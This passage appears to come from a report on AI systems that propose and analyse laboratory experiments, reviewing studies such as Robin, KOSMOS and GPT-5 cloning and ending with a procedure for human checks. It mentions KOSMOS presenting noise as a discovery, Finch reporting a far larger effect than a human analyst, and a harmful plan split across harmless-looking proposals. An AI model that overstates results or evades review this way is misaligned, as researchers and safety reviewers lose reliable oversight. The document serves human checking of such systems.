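### Ideas that look better on paper

A much larger experiment compared how ideas look to readers with how they turn out when carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to turn ideas in natural language processing into finished projects. Human experts had written some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. Anthropic released that model in June 2024, and it is far behind current ones.

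Each researcher named the topics they knew, then received a randomly assigned idea from one of those topics without being told whether a person or a model had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Si and colleagues paid them by the hour, gave them a bonus for finishing and covered their computing costs. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work. One person dropped out because their idea was too vague to carry out, and the others dropped out for personal reasons.

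A separate group of 58 experts then reviewed the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews. In an earlier study, experts had scored the same ideas from written proposals alone. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
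| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before people carried out the ideas, and lower on every measure afterward. The overall score of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas. The human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed.

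The larger fall for AI ideas is statistically solid, but it is much less certain that they ended up worse than the human ideas. If every review counts as separate evidence, human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. However, reviews of the same project are not independent, because a weak project draws low scores from all its reviewers. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the final differences was significant, so the safe conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their lead.

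Poor execution is an obvious alternative explanation, and people did spend less time on the average AI idea (94 hours) than on the average human one (113 hours). However, the reviewers judged the two groups of projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. The people carrying out AI ideas also reported slightly more familiarity with their topics.

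Six of the AI ideas called for human evaluators, such as native speakers rating a model's answers, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The plan to use native speakers had been a major reason readers found one of these ideas exciting, and a later reviewer criticised their absence. The gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded all six projects.

A better explanation is that people reading a proposal tend to assume it will work. One reader wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Reviewers of the finished projects could see that the method often did not beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements that readers of the proposals had mostly overlooked.

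### What this means for choosing by reading

Anyone choosing from a shortlist has to judge proposals before they are run, as the first group of readers did. Si and colleagues found that scores on paper mostly correlated only weakly with scores after execution. For the AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative, meaning that the ideas readers found more exciting tended to do worse. With 24 projects, this negative correlation could easily be a fluke, but it gives no reason to favor exciting ideas.

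A laboratory should expect a larger disappointment than the table shows, because the researchers in the experiment received ideas at random, whereas a laboratory tests the proposals it likes best. If readers' scores contain a lot of error, some of the highest-scoring proposals will be ones that readers overrated. For example, if the correlation between the score on paper and the final score is 0.2, a proposal two standard deviations above average on paper would end up, on average, only 0.4 standard deviations above. This also happens with human proposals, but it matters more with a proposing system because its longer list gives readers more chances to overrate something.

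Readers can correct for some of this by asking about issues that came up only after execution, such as which simple alternative the proposal has to beat, which measurement will show whether it does, and whether the laboratory can pay for that measurement. If a proposal is attractive because of an expensive experiment that nobody will run, the selectors should score the cheaper version they would actually run.

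The ideas in the experiment all concerned new ways of prompting language models, and Si and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other fields. The final scores are also still opinions, though of finished work. Wet-lab researchers testing whether a drug slows bacterial growth get a clearer answer than reviewers of a short paper. Newer models may write more realistic proposals, but better models will also write more persuasively, and nothing in the study suggests that readers would get better at telling the two improvements apart.

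### How scientists judge AI hypotheses about their own work

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also circulated as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, studied the choice of proposals on a much larger scale. Its language-model judges gave almost everything an upper-middle score, but its human data are more useful for selection.

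The team collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, with smaller numbers in chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's research question and its background, leaving out the paper's own hypotheses. Twenty-six models, all from 2025 or earlier, then proposed hypotheses for each question. They included small chat models, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, and two systems that search the web.

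The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 took part, or about 6%. Each received five AI hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to be clearly different from one another. After a short test of whether they understood the criteria, they rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also rated how likely they were to study it for a new paper. The team collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The people who answered resembled those who didn't in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, which makes it less likely that the low response rate skewed the results.

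The scientists preferred hypotheses they thought were likely to be true. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more likely to be true than another, their willingness to study it was 0.31 points higher, with the other ratings held equal. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and one for novelty added 0.12. Probability counted for slightly more in biology and medicine than in social science, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the cost of failed experiments. The leukaemia team's first choice of drugs also fits this preference for safe ideas.

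Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Similarity is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a program calculates from the meaning of two texts. A 0.1 rise in similarity added about 0.13 to a scientist's willingness to study the idea, about as much as a one-point rise in the feasibility rating. More similar hypotheses also got higher ratings for feasibility and probability, and lower ratings for novelty.

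Bao and colleagues call this a bias, which is only partly fair. These authors had already finished the research. If their hypothesis had held up, a similar one was more likely to be true, and they were in a good position to know that. The preference becomes a problem when a laboratory is choosing what to test and passes over a better idea because it is unfamiliar. The laboratory could also pay for a system meant to widen its options, then choose the ones closest to what it was already doing.

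More highly cited scientists were slightly less willing to take up AI ideas than less cited colleagues, though both rated the ideas' quality about the same. The difference between the bottom and the top of the citation ranking was only 0.16 points on the nine-point scale, so it would rarely decide a choice, but it suggests that something besides quality affects the decision. All the participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and the survey did not test how they would have rated the same ideas without that label.

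The survey measures what scientists say they would pursue. Nobody ran experiments on the hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether the scientists' favourites were the right ones. Si and colleagues found that readers' ratings of promise did not predict results well, which gives some reason to doubt that they were.

Bao and colleagues also estimated how often reviewers agree, using reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, mostly to computer-science conferences. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer had the same preference 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in taste, but if a laboratory lets one person choose from the shortlist, a colleague might well have chosen differently.

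When three language models compared pairs of hypotheses, they agreed with the scientist's preference between 53% and 61% of the time. Their choices also changed when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning. Because the tasks differ, these figures don't show that models judge as well as reviewers do, but they are close enough to the reviewers' figures that a laboratory should not assume its own judgment of the list is much more reliable than the system's.

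Every model in the survey, including those with web search, was less likely than human scientists to propose that something has no effect. Such hypotheses can be valuable, and people can easily add them to the lists. If a laboratory's plans depend on two drugs interacting, showing that they don't could save a year of work. A proposing system will probably not suggest that test, so someone in the laboratory has to propose it.

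### A procedure for choosing

Each step of the procedure below addresses a weakness in the studies above, but no one has tested the procedure as a whole. It assumes that the laboratory with the resistant bacteria has the resources to test twelve drugs, and that one member, the coordinator, prepares the material and has no vote.

1. Write the criteria before anyone opens the list. The fixed limits in the research goal can serve as requirements, and the laboratory can add preferences, such as a mechanism that it hasn't tried. It should also define a hit in advance, for example a drug that halves growth at a dose patients already tolerate, and name the existing antibiotic that it has to beat. Otherwise people tend to discover that their criteria favour whichever proposal they liked first.

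2. Collect human proposals, also before anyone opens the list. Each member writes down the drugs they would test if the system didn't exist, using whatever they know, including failed experiments and results from last month. Peltz's two picks followed the published literature, which is what the system reads too. The laboratory learns more from a comparison with people's best guesses. At least one member should propose something that they expect to have no effect, if such a result would change the laboratory's plans.

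3. Add some lower-ranked proposals. The coordinator removes anything dangerous or impossible, then draws a few proposals at random from below the point where the laboratory would normally stop reading. These show whether the ranking is any use. If they succeed as often as the top ten, the laboratory can stop paying attention to the order.

4. Hide who proposed what. The coordinator rewrites every proposal in the same short format: the drug, the expected effect, the reason, the main evidence against it, and the cost of the test. Ratings and names come off, and the order is random. This removes the polished prose that may help AI proposals on paper, along with any dislike of AI or deference to the head of the laboratory. It won't work perfectly, since people recognise their own ideas and sometimes their colleagues' ideas. Anyone who does should say so and skip that proposal.

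5. Have at least two people score the proposals separately. Each gives a percentage chance that the test will produce a hit, then a judgement of how useful a hit would be. They should discuss only the proposals on which they disagree widely. Keeping the two questions apart stops an exciting outcome from making a proposal seem more likely to work. The percentages also let the laboratory check afterwards whether its members are any good at predicting.

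6. Reserve places for each source. Of the twelve tests, six might go to the system's top-ranked proposals, three to human proposals and three to the random draw. Within the first two groups, the coordinator takes the proposals with the best scores from step 5. The random ones go ahead whatever their scores, since dropping the unpopular ones would defeat their purpose. The people running the tests should not know which group a drug belongs to.

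7. Record the rejections. For every proposal that the laboratory turned down, it should keep the source, the system's rank, the scores and a one-line reason, such as "too expensive" or "we tried something similar in 2023". When another group later publishes a result on one of the rejected drugs, the laboratory can find out whether its reason was a good one. If most rejections give the same reason, the laboratory should add it to the goal for the next run.

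One round of testing will not give reliable hit rates. If all three randomly chosen drugs fail, the true hit rate among lower-ranked proposals could still be as high as 63% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). After five rounds and fifteen failures, the limit falls to 18%. A laboratory therefore has to keep consistent records and use the same definition of a hit across projects, or pool results with other laboratories that use the same system.

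Reserving places for lower-ranked proposals leaves fewer for the proposals that people believe in. When a cell test costs a few hundred pounds, reserving three places out of twelve is a cheap way to find out whether the ranking works. If each test takes a month and the laboratory can run only four a year, it might reserve one place a year and accept that it will learn slowly. The other steps take a few hours of reading and writing, so even a laboratory with a single test to run can do them.

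## Running the experiment and reading the result

When a laboratory tests a drug from its shortlist of proposals and finds no effect, either the hypothesis was wrong or something went wrong in the test. Usually only the people who ran the test can tell which.

### What the person at the bench adds

A written protocol leaves out much of what a trained technician does, so someone can follow it and still skip those steps. In the laboratory with the resistant bacteria, the protocol might read "add the drug and incubate overnight". The technician also knows to warm the drug stock until the crystals dissolve, start from a fresh culture because an old one grows slowly, and avoid the outer wells of the plate because they dry out.

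Technicians also notice things nobody asked them to measure. A faint ring of crystals in a well, for example, means much of the drug never reached the cells. The AI system can use these details only if somebody enters them. If the laboratory uploads only growth readings, the system will treat the undissolved drug as ineffective in its next round of proposals.

A person can also refuse an unsafe step. A model may copy a step that was safe in the original paper but is dangerous in this lab, such as rinsing plates with bleach when the waste bottle already contains acid, which releases chlorine gas. Software filters can check the wording of a goal or hypothesis, but a trained technician knows what is in the bottle and will refuse. The technician should also stop and ask before running a follow-up experiment that would leave the lab with a more resistant strain than it started with.

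### How execution can fail a good hypothesis

Suppose that 30% of the drugs a laboratory tests actually work. A careful test detects 90% of the working drugs and wrongly passes 5% of the useless ones. A drug that fails this test still has about a 4% chance of working. If sloppy technique lets the test detect only half of the working drugs, that chance rises to 18%. The AI system then compounds the error by avoiding similar drugs in its later proposals.

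The dose is easy to get wrong. When Ghareeb and colleagues tested Robin's proposals, they took concentrations from published studies and used the highest where they found several. They list 1 micromolar for fingolimod and 10 millimolar, ten thousand times as much, for its close relative siponimod. That may be a misprint. If it isn't, the dose could have killed the cells, in which case the test would not show what siponimod does at a sensible dose.

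### Beginners with and without a chatbot

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far written help from AI can replace bench skill. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

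Participants received goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. There were five tasks: pipetting accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling rings of DNA called plasmids, making a virus used to carry genes into cells, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was completing all three middle tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

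That difference is one person, so it doesn't show that the models did harm, and it is only weak evidence that they didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Modest help fits the data best, and a very large effect is unlikely.

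The models helped most with growing cells, where 69% of their users succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. They helped least with assembling DNA, which depends on exact sequences and the right reagents. The models often got both wrong. Their users asked for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones. A beginner has little chance of spotting a wrong sequence, whereas an experienced biologist might check it in a few minutes.

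Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better from a demonstration than from text. That is plausible, but more than half of the internet group grew cells on their own, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor.

The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 available only in the later weeks. All of these are now well behind the best models. Newer models probably make fewer sequence errors, since those are mistakes in text, but we can't tell from the trial whether they would also help people more with their technique. We can also learn little from it about trained staff, who can fill the gaps in a written plan themselves.

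### Carrying out a model's protocol as written

*Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes OpenAI's work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. The task was molecular cloning, which here meant joining a gene to a plasmid and getting bacteria to take it up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard commercial method, and trained scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and uploaded the data. The scientists gave the model no advice beyond answering clarifying questions, and they postponed a proposal only if it needed a reagent they didn't have to hand.

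For the joining step, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions in each of five rounds, 44 in all. The scientists ran each one once and gave the model the best results before the next round. Running each reaction only once saves time, but it makes it easier to mistake a lucky measurement for a real improvement. If none of the 44 reactions had been any better than the standard method, and each measurement had a typical error of 30%, the best one would still have looked about 66% better.

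The team therefore retested the top eight reactions, and many of the gains shrank. The reaction that held up came from the fifth round and added two proteins, RecA and gp32, that help matching DNA ends pair. In three independent repeats, it was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard method. A second change, to the step in which bacteria take up the DNA, gave a 36-fold improvement. Together, the two changes gave 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA.

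Most of the headline figure therefore came from the very simple second change. GPT-5 proposed spinning the bacteria down, removing half the liquid and mixing them again before adding the DNA, all at 4°C. Researchers usually avoid handling these cells that way because they consider them fragile. A technician who trusted that rule might have quietly skipped the step, and the team would have missed its biggest gain. It is sensible to let people refuse dangerous steps, but to ask them to run steps they merely expect to fail, on a small scale if expensive, and to write down their doubts.

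OpenAI was evaluating its own model on a single cloning set-up, and it doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the simpler standard one for most purposes. The laboratory practice is still worth copying, especially the retests. Skill also mattered, since a robot running one of the improved protocols got a similar relative gain but only about a tenth as many colonies as people did.

### What Robin and its operators each did

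Robin had to interpret messier data than GPT-5, which received easily read colony counts. Robin's study of dry age-related macular degeneration is the most complete published example of a system that proposed the experiments and analysed the results while people did the laboratory work.

Robin read 151 papers to produce its ten possible mechanisms, and a language-model judge ranked phagocytosis first. In phagocytosis, cells swallow and digest material. A layer of cells behind the retina uses it to clear worn-out fragments of the light-sensing cells, and it works poorly in people with the disease. Robin then read about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might strengthen the process, and ranked them.

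Ghareeb and colleagues report that the judge's top ten drugs included, on average, 7.25 of the experts' top ten, but the researchers had used experts' comparisons to write the judge's instructions, so some agreement was built in.

The team tested the top five candidates. One of them, the protein MFGE8, was also the study's positive control, a treatment already expected to work and included to check that the test can detect an effect. The researchers gave retinal cells a drug for an hour, then added particles that glow once a cell has swallowed them. Three hours later, they measured each cell's glow with a flow cytometer.

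Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, which the tested cells clear away in the eye. The researchers used commercial *E. coli* particles instead because they were easier to get. The substitution was reasonable but changed the question slightly, because a drug that helps the cells swallow bits of bacteria may not help them as much with the material they normally clear.

The clear success was Y-27632, which blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Ghareeb and colleagues traced the suggestion to a single paper in Robin's search that described the drug as improving phagocytosis in retinal cells that were bad at it. The first round thus repeated a known effect. The researchers claim novelty for the proposal to use the drug against the dry form of the disease.

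Robin next proposed an experiment to show which genes become more active in cells treated with Y-27632. People ran it and matched the raw readings to the human genome, and Finch, Robin's data-analysis program, compared the treated cells with untreated ones. The activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, had tripled. That could matter for the disease, but the experiment couldn't show whether ROCK inhibitors specifically raise ABCA1 activity or whether it rises whenever cells swallow more.

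In the last round, the researchers tested ten more of Robin's suggestions. Ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, approved in Japan for glaucoma, performed best. In Finch's analysis, it raised phagocytosis 7.5-fold, more than Y-27632 did. The comparison was uneven because the cells got ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a firm ranking would need longer tests at several doses.

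It is also unclear how many drugs the team tried. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, write that the first round covered ten, not five. The list of concentrations in the preprint supports ten. It has 21 compounds, two of which were added to the cells together, so there were 20 candidates, or ten in each round. The number affects any estimate of how often Robin's suggestions succeed.

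### How people checked Robin's analysis

An experienced analyst had made many of the important decisions before Finch opened the data. In written instructions, people told Finch which control well to use when separating live single cells from debris, asked it to correct for differences between plates, and recommended a statistical test. These instructions make it hard to accept Rodriques and colleagues' claim that the study's "intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven".

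Finch can reach different answers on different runs, even with the same instructions and data. Ghareeb and colleagues therefore ran it several times and kept the findings on which most runs agreed, combining eight runs for the gene experiment. Repetition works well against random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that every run shares, such as one in the instructions.

The stronger check was a separate human analysis of the flow-cytometry and gene data. Its results were similar to Finch's for the first round and for the genes. In the last round, both analyses found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis, but the increase was 1.75-fold in the human analysis and 7.5-fold in Finch's.

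A drug that raises phagocytosis by 75% may still be worth studying, but it is much less impressive than one that raises it by 650%. Ghareeb and colleagues don't explain the gap, though they describe one difference in method. The human analyst also subtracted the background light that cells give off without any particles. That step normally makes a fold increase larger. For example, if the signal is 200 in treated cells and 100 in untreated cells, the increase is 2-fold, and subtracting 20 from both makes it 2.25-fold. Something else must explain why the human analyst's figure is lower, and until someone finds it, that figure is safer to plan around.

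In May 2026, Rodriques and colleagues added that the published version of the study includes tests in retinal cells grown from human donors' stem cells, which are more like the cells in the eye than the standard cell line is. They also highlight KL001, an experimental drug that Robin proposed to improve phagocytosis by acting on the cell's daily clock. Nobody has given KL001 to a person. According to Nature Asia, the journal paper stresses that the treatments still need preclinical and clinical testing.

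### What a null model is

The Robin study had a human analysis to compare with Finch's. When a system finds a pattern in existing data, another check is to compare the pattern with a null model, which describes the results expected if the claim were false.

Suppose the laboratory has measured how well an antibiotic works on four strains of bacteria, and the system claims that the activity of the pump genes predicts the result. The data fit a perfect pattern, in which the antibiotic is weaker against strains with more active pumps. Under the null model, pump activity is unrelated to the antibiotic's effect, so all 24 possible orders of the strains are equally likely. One order matches the claim exactly and one reverses it exactly, so a perfect pattern in either direction would appear by chance in 2 cases out of 24, or 8%. With six strains there would be 720 possible orders, and a perfect pattern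 would appear by chance only 0.3% of the time.

Gene data usually need a different null model, because many genes rise and fall together and almost any group of them will correlate with something. Researchers typically pick thousands of random groups of genes and check how often one does as well as the group in the claim.

### Three of KOSMOS's claims put to the test

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) used this approach on KOSMOS, an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and writes up its conclusions, and that shares several developers with Robin. They took three hypotheses that KOSMOS had drawn from public datasets in radiation biology, rebuilt the analysis for each, and compared the result with thousands of random picks.

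| KOSMOS's claim | Data | Null model | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that protects against cancer | 4 human cell lines | 10,000 random sets of five genes | Correlation of −0.40, the wrong direction; 75.6% of random sets had one at least as strong | Refuted |
| Two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how strongly breast cancer cells switch other genes off or on after radiation | 16 cell lines | 10,000 random genes for each | OGT: 0.23, matched by 34% of random genes. CDO1: 0.70, matched by 0.39% | OGT not supported, CDO1 well supported |
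| The activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | 5,000 random sets of 12 genes | Ranked patients by risk better than 98% of random sets, but 37% showed as large a difference in risk | Uncertain |

The verdict on the p53 claim is too strong. With only four cell lines, even a perfect correlation would turn up by luck about 8% of the time, as in the bacteria example, so the data could never have met the usual 5% standard. Of the 24 possible orders, 18 (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other, which is very close to what the random genes produced. The result therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim, and KOSMOS should not have drawn a conclusion from four cell lines.

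CDO1 is unusual, since only about 39 of 10,000 random genes in the null model did as well. But KOSMOS already had these data when it selected CDO1, and a search through thousands of genes would almost certainly find one that did this well even if none of them mattered. Nusrat and Nusrat note that KOSMOS also drew on the literature about metabolism and stress, which makes a lucky pick less likely, and they accept that a proper test would need new data. A laboratory could measure CDO1 in a new set of breast cancer lines and then irradiate them.

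The prostate result shows why it helps to compare a gene set with random sets as well as with chance. The 12 genes predicted the return of cancer convincingly by an ordinary statistical test (p = 0.007). But Nusrat and Nusrat point out that many random sets also predict it, probably because they include genes that track how fast cells divide. Doctors can already measure that, so the 12 genes may add little.

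Three hypotheses are far too few to estimate how often KOSMOS is right, but its write-ups showed a problem. KOSMOS presented the p53 link as an interesting discovery even though the evidence was no better than noise. Nusrat and Nusrat warn that the system's fluent explanations can hide this kind of weakness. A reader who had only the text would have struggled to tell the p53 claim from the CDO1 claim.

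### Was the answer already in the literature?

Co-Scientist proposed that mobile DNA elements use the tails of different phages, which matched the Imperial team's unpublished result. People disagree about whether a careful reader could have worked out the answer from earlier papers, so it is unclear how much credit the system deserves.

The elements build their own protein shell but not the tail that injects DNA into a new cell. Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023), including one of the Imperial scientists, had already shown in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature* that the elements take their tails from phages. The missing step was that a single element can use tails from phages that infect different species, which lets it enter new hosts.

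That is a short step for a specialist who had read the 2023 paper. The question also helped, because asking why these elements turn up in so many species amounts to asking what determines which cells they can enter, and in phages that is largely the tail. On this view, Co-Scientist read the existing work competently.

The defence is that nobody had published the answer, and that a system like this is meant to connect scattered findings. Many drug discoveries have come only after someone connected findings that had been available for years. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Researchers understood its action well by 2010 but found only ten years later that it could protect hearing.

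Both sides could be right, because they disagree mainly about what would count as impressive. Google could set a human baseline by giving the same question to ten phage biologists who know the 2023 paper but not the later result. If eight of them suggested tails from other species, Co-Scientist would have matched an ordinary specialist. If none did, the claim of a real contribution would be much stronger. Without that comparison, the case shows only that the system can reach a correct answer close to the existing literature.

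### Who found the enzyme system?

The credit dispute of September 2026 is harder to settle because it involves unpublished work. It concerns Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which announced early results from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, and a related system could be valuable.

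According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents running on Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats in phages, beside one of these genes and another gene of unknown function. Anthropic named the arrangement ART. The company describes its scientists' guidance as "only high-level direction", and people carried out all the laboratory experiments.

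Those experiments support the fairly narrow claim that the repeats produce small RNA molecules. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the team first found many of these molecules in data from a 2022 experiment, in which other researchers had recorded the RNA that bacteria and a virus produced during infection. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs again. Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNAs or that the system can edit genes. In TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in Claude'u virüslerin genetik kodu ile çalışmaya başladı*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who was not involved, calls the results very interesting but preliminary.

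Parts of the finding were not new. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, notes that other scientists had already identified the enzyme in a virus, and that Claude's contribution was recognising the importance of the repeats and the neighbouring gene. Hindustan Times adds that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. According to his account in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the RNAs more than a year ago using the same 2022 data. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude, and he worries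 that Anthropic used them to train later models. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, also reports his view that the finding matched his team's work.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them.

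Mestre may have been first even if nothing leaked. If his group used the same public data, those data were enough for a person to make the finding, and Claude could have made it from them too. His account therefore makes an independent discovery by Claude more plausible, but it also strengthens his claim to have made the finding earlier. Anthropic's statement that nobody had published the system doesn't refute that claim, since he never said he had published it.

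Most of the evidence that would settle these points is private. Dated drafts could show what Mestre knew and when. The agents' logs could show whether Claude reached the repeats by working through the DNA, but they couldn't rule out that something in its training had made it more likely to look there. Ruling that out would take records of the training data, ideally held by someone outside the company.

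No laboratory experiment can show who first thought of looking for the small RNAs, because they would appear in *E. coli* whoever had the idea. A laboratory that works with a proposing system can at least protect its claim to its own ideas by checking how the provider may use uploads and keeping a dated copy of the ideas before sharing them.

### Checks before believing a result

The checks below apply to the laboratory's pump hypothesis, that a blood-pressure drug lets an old antibiotic work again. They mostly take planning rather than money.

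Besides defining a hit, the laboratory should write down before the experiment how it will analyse the data, which wells it may exclude, and what result would make it give up the hypothesis, because a language model can explain almost any outcome convincingly after the fact. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before participants started work. After the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for the virus task because of limits in the DNA they had supplied. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour one group. They also reported the change.

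Someone who isn't analysing the data should replace the drug names with codes, whether the analyst is a person or software. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups together so the people judging them couldn't tell whose work they were looking at. Finch received a file that matched each well to its drug, along with a request to find drugs that increased the signal, but it could have worked from coded wells. A person should separately analyse the same coded file and compare effect sizes with the software's before anyone reveals the codes. A gap like the one between 7.5-fold and 1.75-fold would then be a reason to recheck both analyses against the data.

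An experiment should include a control that could show the proposed explanation is wrong. OpenAI's team suspected that the new temperatures and timings, rather than the two added proteins, might explain why its improved reaction worked better. The team ran versions without the proteins, and efficiency fell. If efficiency had stayed the same, the proteins could not have been the explanation. For the pump hypothesis, the laboratory can test the blood-pressure drug on a strain that has no pumps. If the hypothesis is right, the drug should not change how well the antibiotic works on that strain. If it helps there too, the drug may still be useful, but for some other reason, and the laboratory should say so before it asks the system for more proposals that assume the pumps matter.

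## Which mistakes people can still catch and stop

How well people can correct a system that proposes experiments depends on the kind of mistake, and the table compares five kinds. Testing the blood-pressure drug on bacteria without pumps can show that a hypothesis is false, but it can't undo a dangerous experiment that somebody has already run or reveal a good one that never reached the shortlist.

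| Mistake | Who can catch it | When | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false hypothesis | Whoever runs or repeats the test | When the results come in | The laboratory wastes time on follow-up work |
| A dangerous experiment | Reviewers, a safety committee, the technician | Only before it starts | Someone may suffer harm that nobody can undo |
| A wrong reading of data | A second analyst | While the raw data still exist | Later proposals build on the mistake |
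| A useful experiment never proposed | Someone with ideas of their own | Perhaps years later, when another group publishes | Nobody notices the loss |
| A harmful plan spread over many harmless-looking proposals | Someone who sees all the proposals together | Before the last pieces are in place | Every approval looks reasonable and the harm still occurs |

### False hypotheses, dangerous experiments and misread data

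People are best at catching false hypotheses, because a laboratory test can expose them. In the earlier example, 30% of the drugs a laboratory tests work, and the test passes 90% of those and 5% of the rest. A drug that passes once has an 89% chance of working, and this rises above 99% if it also passes an independent repeat.

Repeating a test helps much less if both runs share a fault. If the laboratory measures growth with a dye that glows in living cells, a drug that dims the dye will look like a hit every time. Someone has to count colonies on a plate to catch the error. People also need to control the choice of test. Robin chose the assay as well as the drugs, and a system that chooses both can make a false hypothesis look true by choosing a poor assay.

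Reviewers have to stop a dangerous experiment before it is run, because its results come too late to prevent the harm. Suppose three reviewers each miss one dangerous proposal in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a thousand gets past all three. If they all rely on a risk summary that the system wrote, they will tend to miss the same proposals, and as many as one in ten could get through. Reviewers should therefore read the protocol before the summary. They also need different kinds of knowledge, since a technician can see that two chemicals shouldn't mix but may not know that the experiment's results would help someone make a pathogen harder to treat.

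A misreading of data is easier to correct, since anyone with the raw measurements can analyse them again. But if a laboratory feeds a figure as doubtful as Finch's for ripasudil back to the system before checking it, the next two shortlists may fill up with similar drugs. A second analysis takes a few days, so it makes sense to finish it before starting the next run.

### The experiment nobody proposes

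Laboratory staff can reject a bad experiment that the AI system proposes. They can easily miss a useful experiment that it leaves out, because no failed test or accident draws attention to the omission and the shortlist still looks complete.

Better software would reduce this problem but not end it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a hypothesis-generating system called Scientist AI and accept that it could miss good theories. They compare its search to that of a person with poor eyesight trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, who may miss some unless they visit every spot. As a partial remedy, they propose giving the system every theory that scientists have already proposed, so that it at least doesn't overlook those.

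A laboratory can roughly estimate how many worthwhile experiments both it and the system have missed by using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose its members write down ten experiments worth doing before they open the system's list of thirty, and three appear on both lists. If the lists were independent, the estimated total would be 10 × 30 / 3, or 100 worthwhile experiments, of which the two lists together contain only 37. People and the system read many of the same papers, so their lists probably overlap more than independent ones would, and the true number of missing experiments is likely to be higher. A large overlap therefore doesn't show that the lists are complete. When many laboratories use the same system, its omissions can also skew what a whole field studies.

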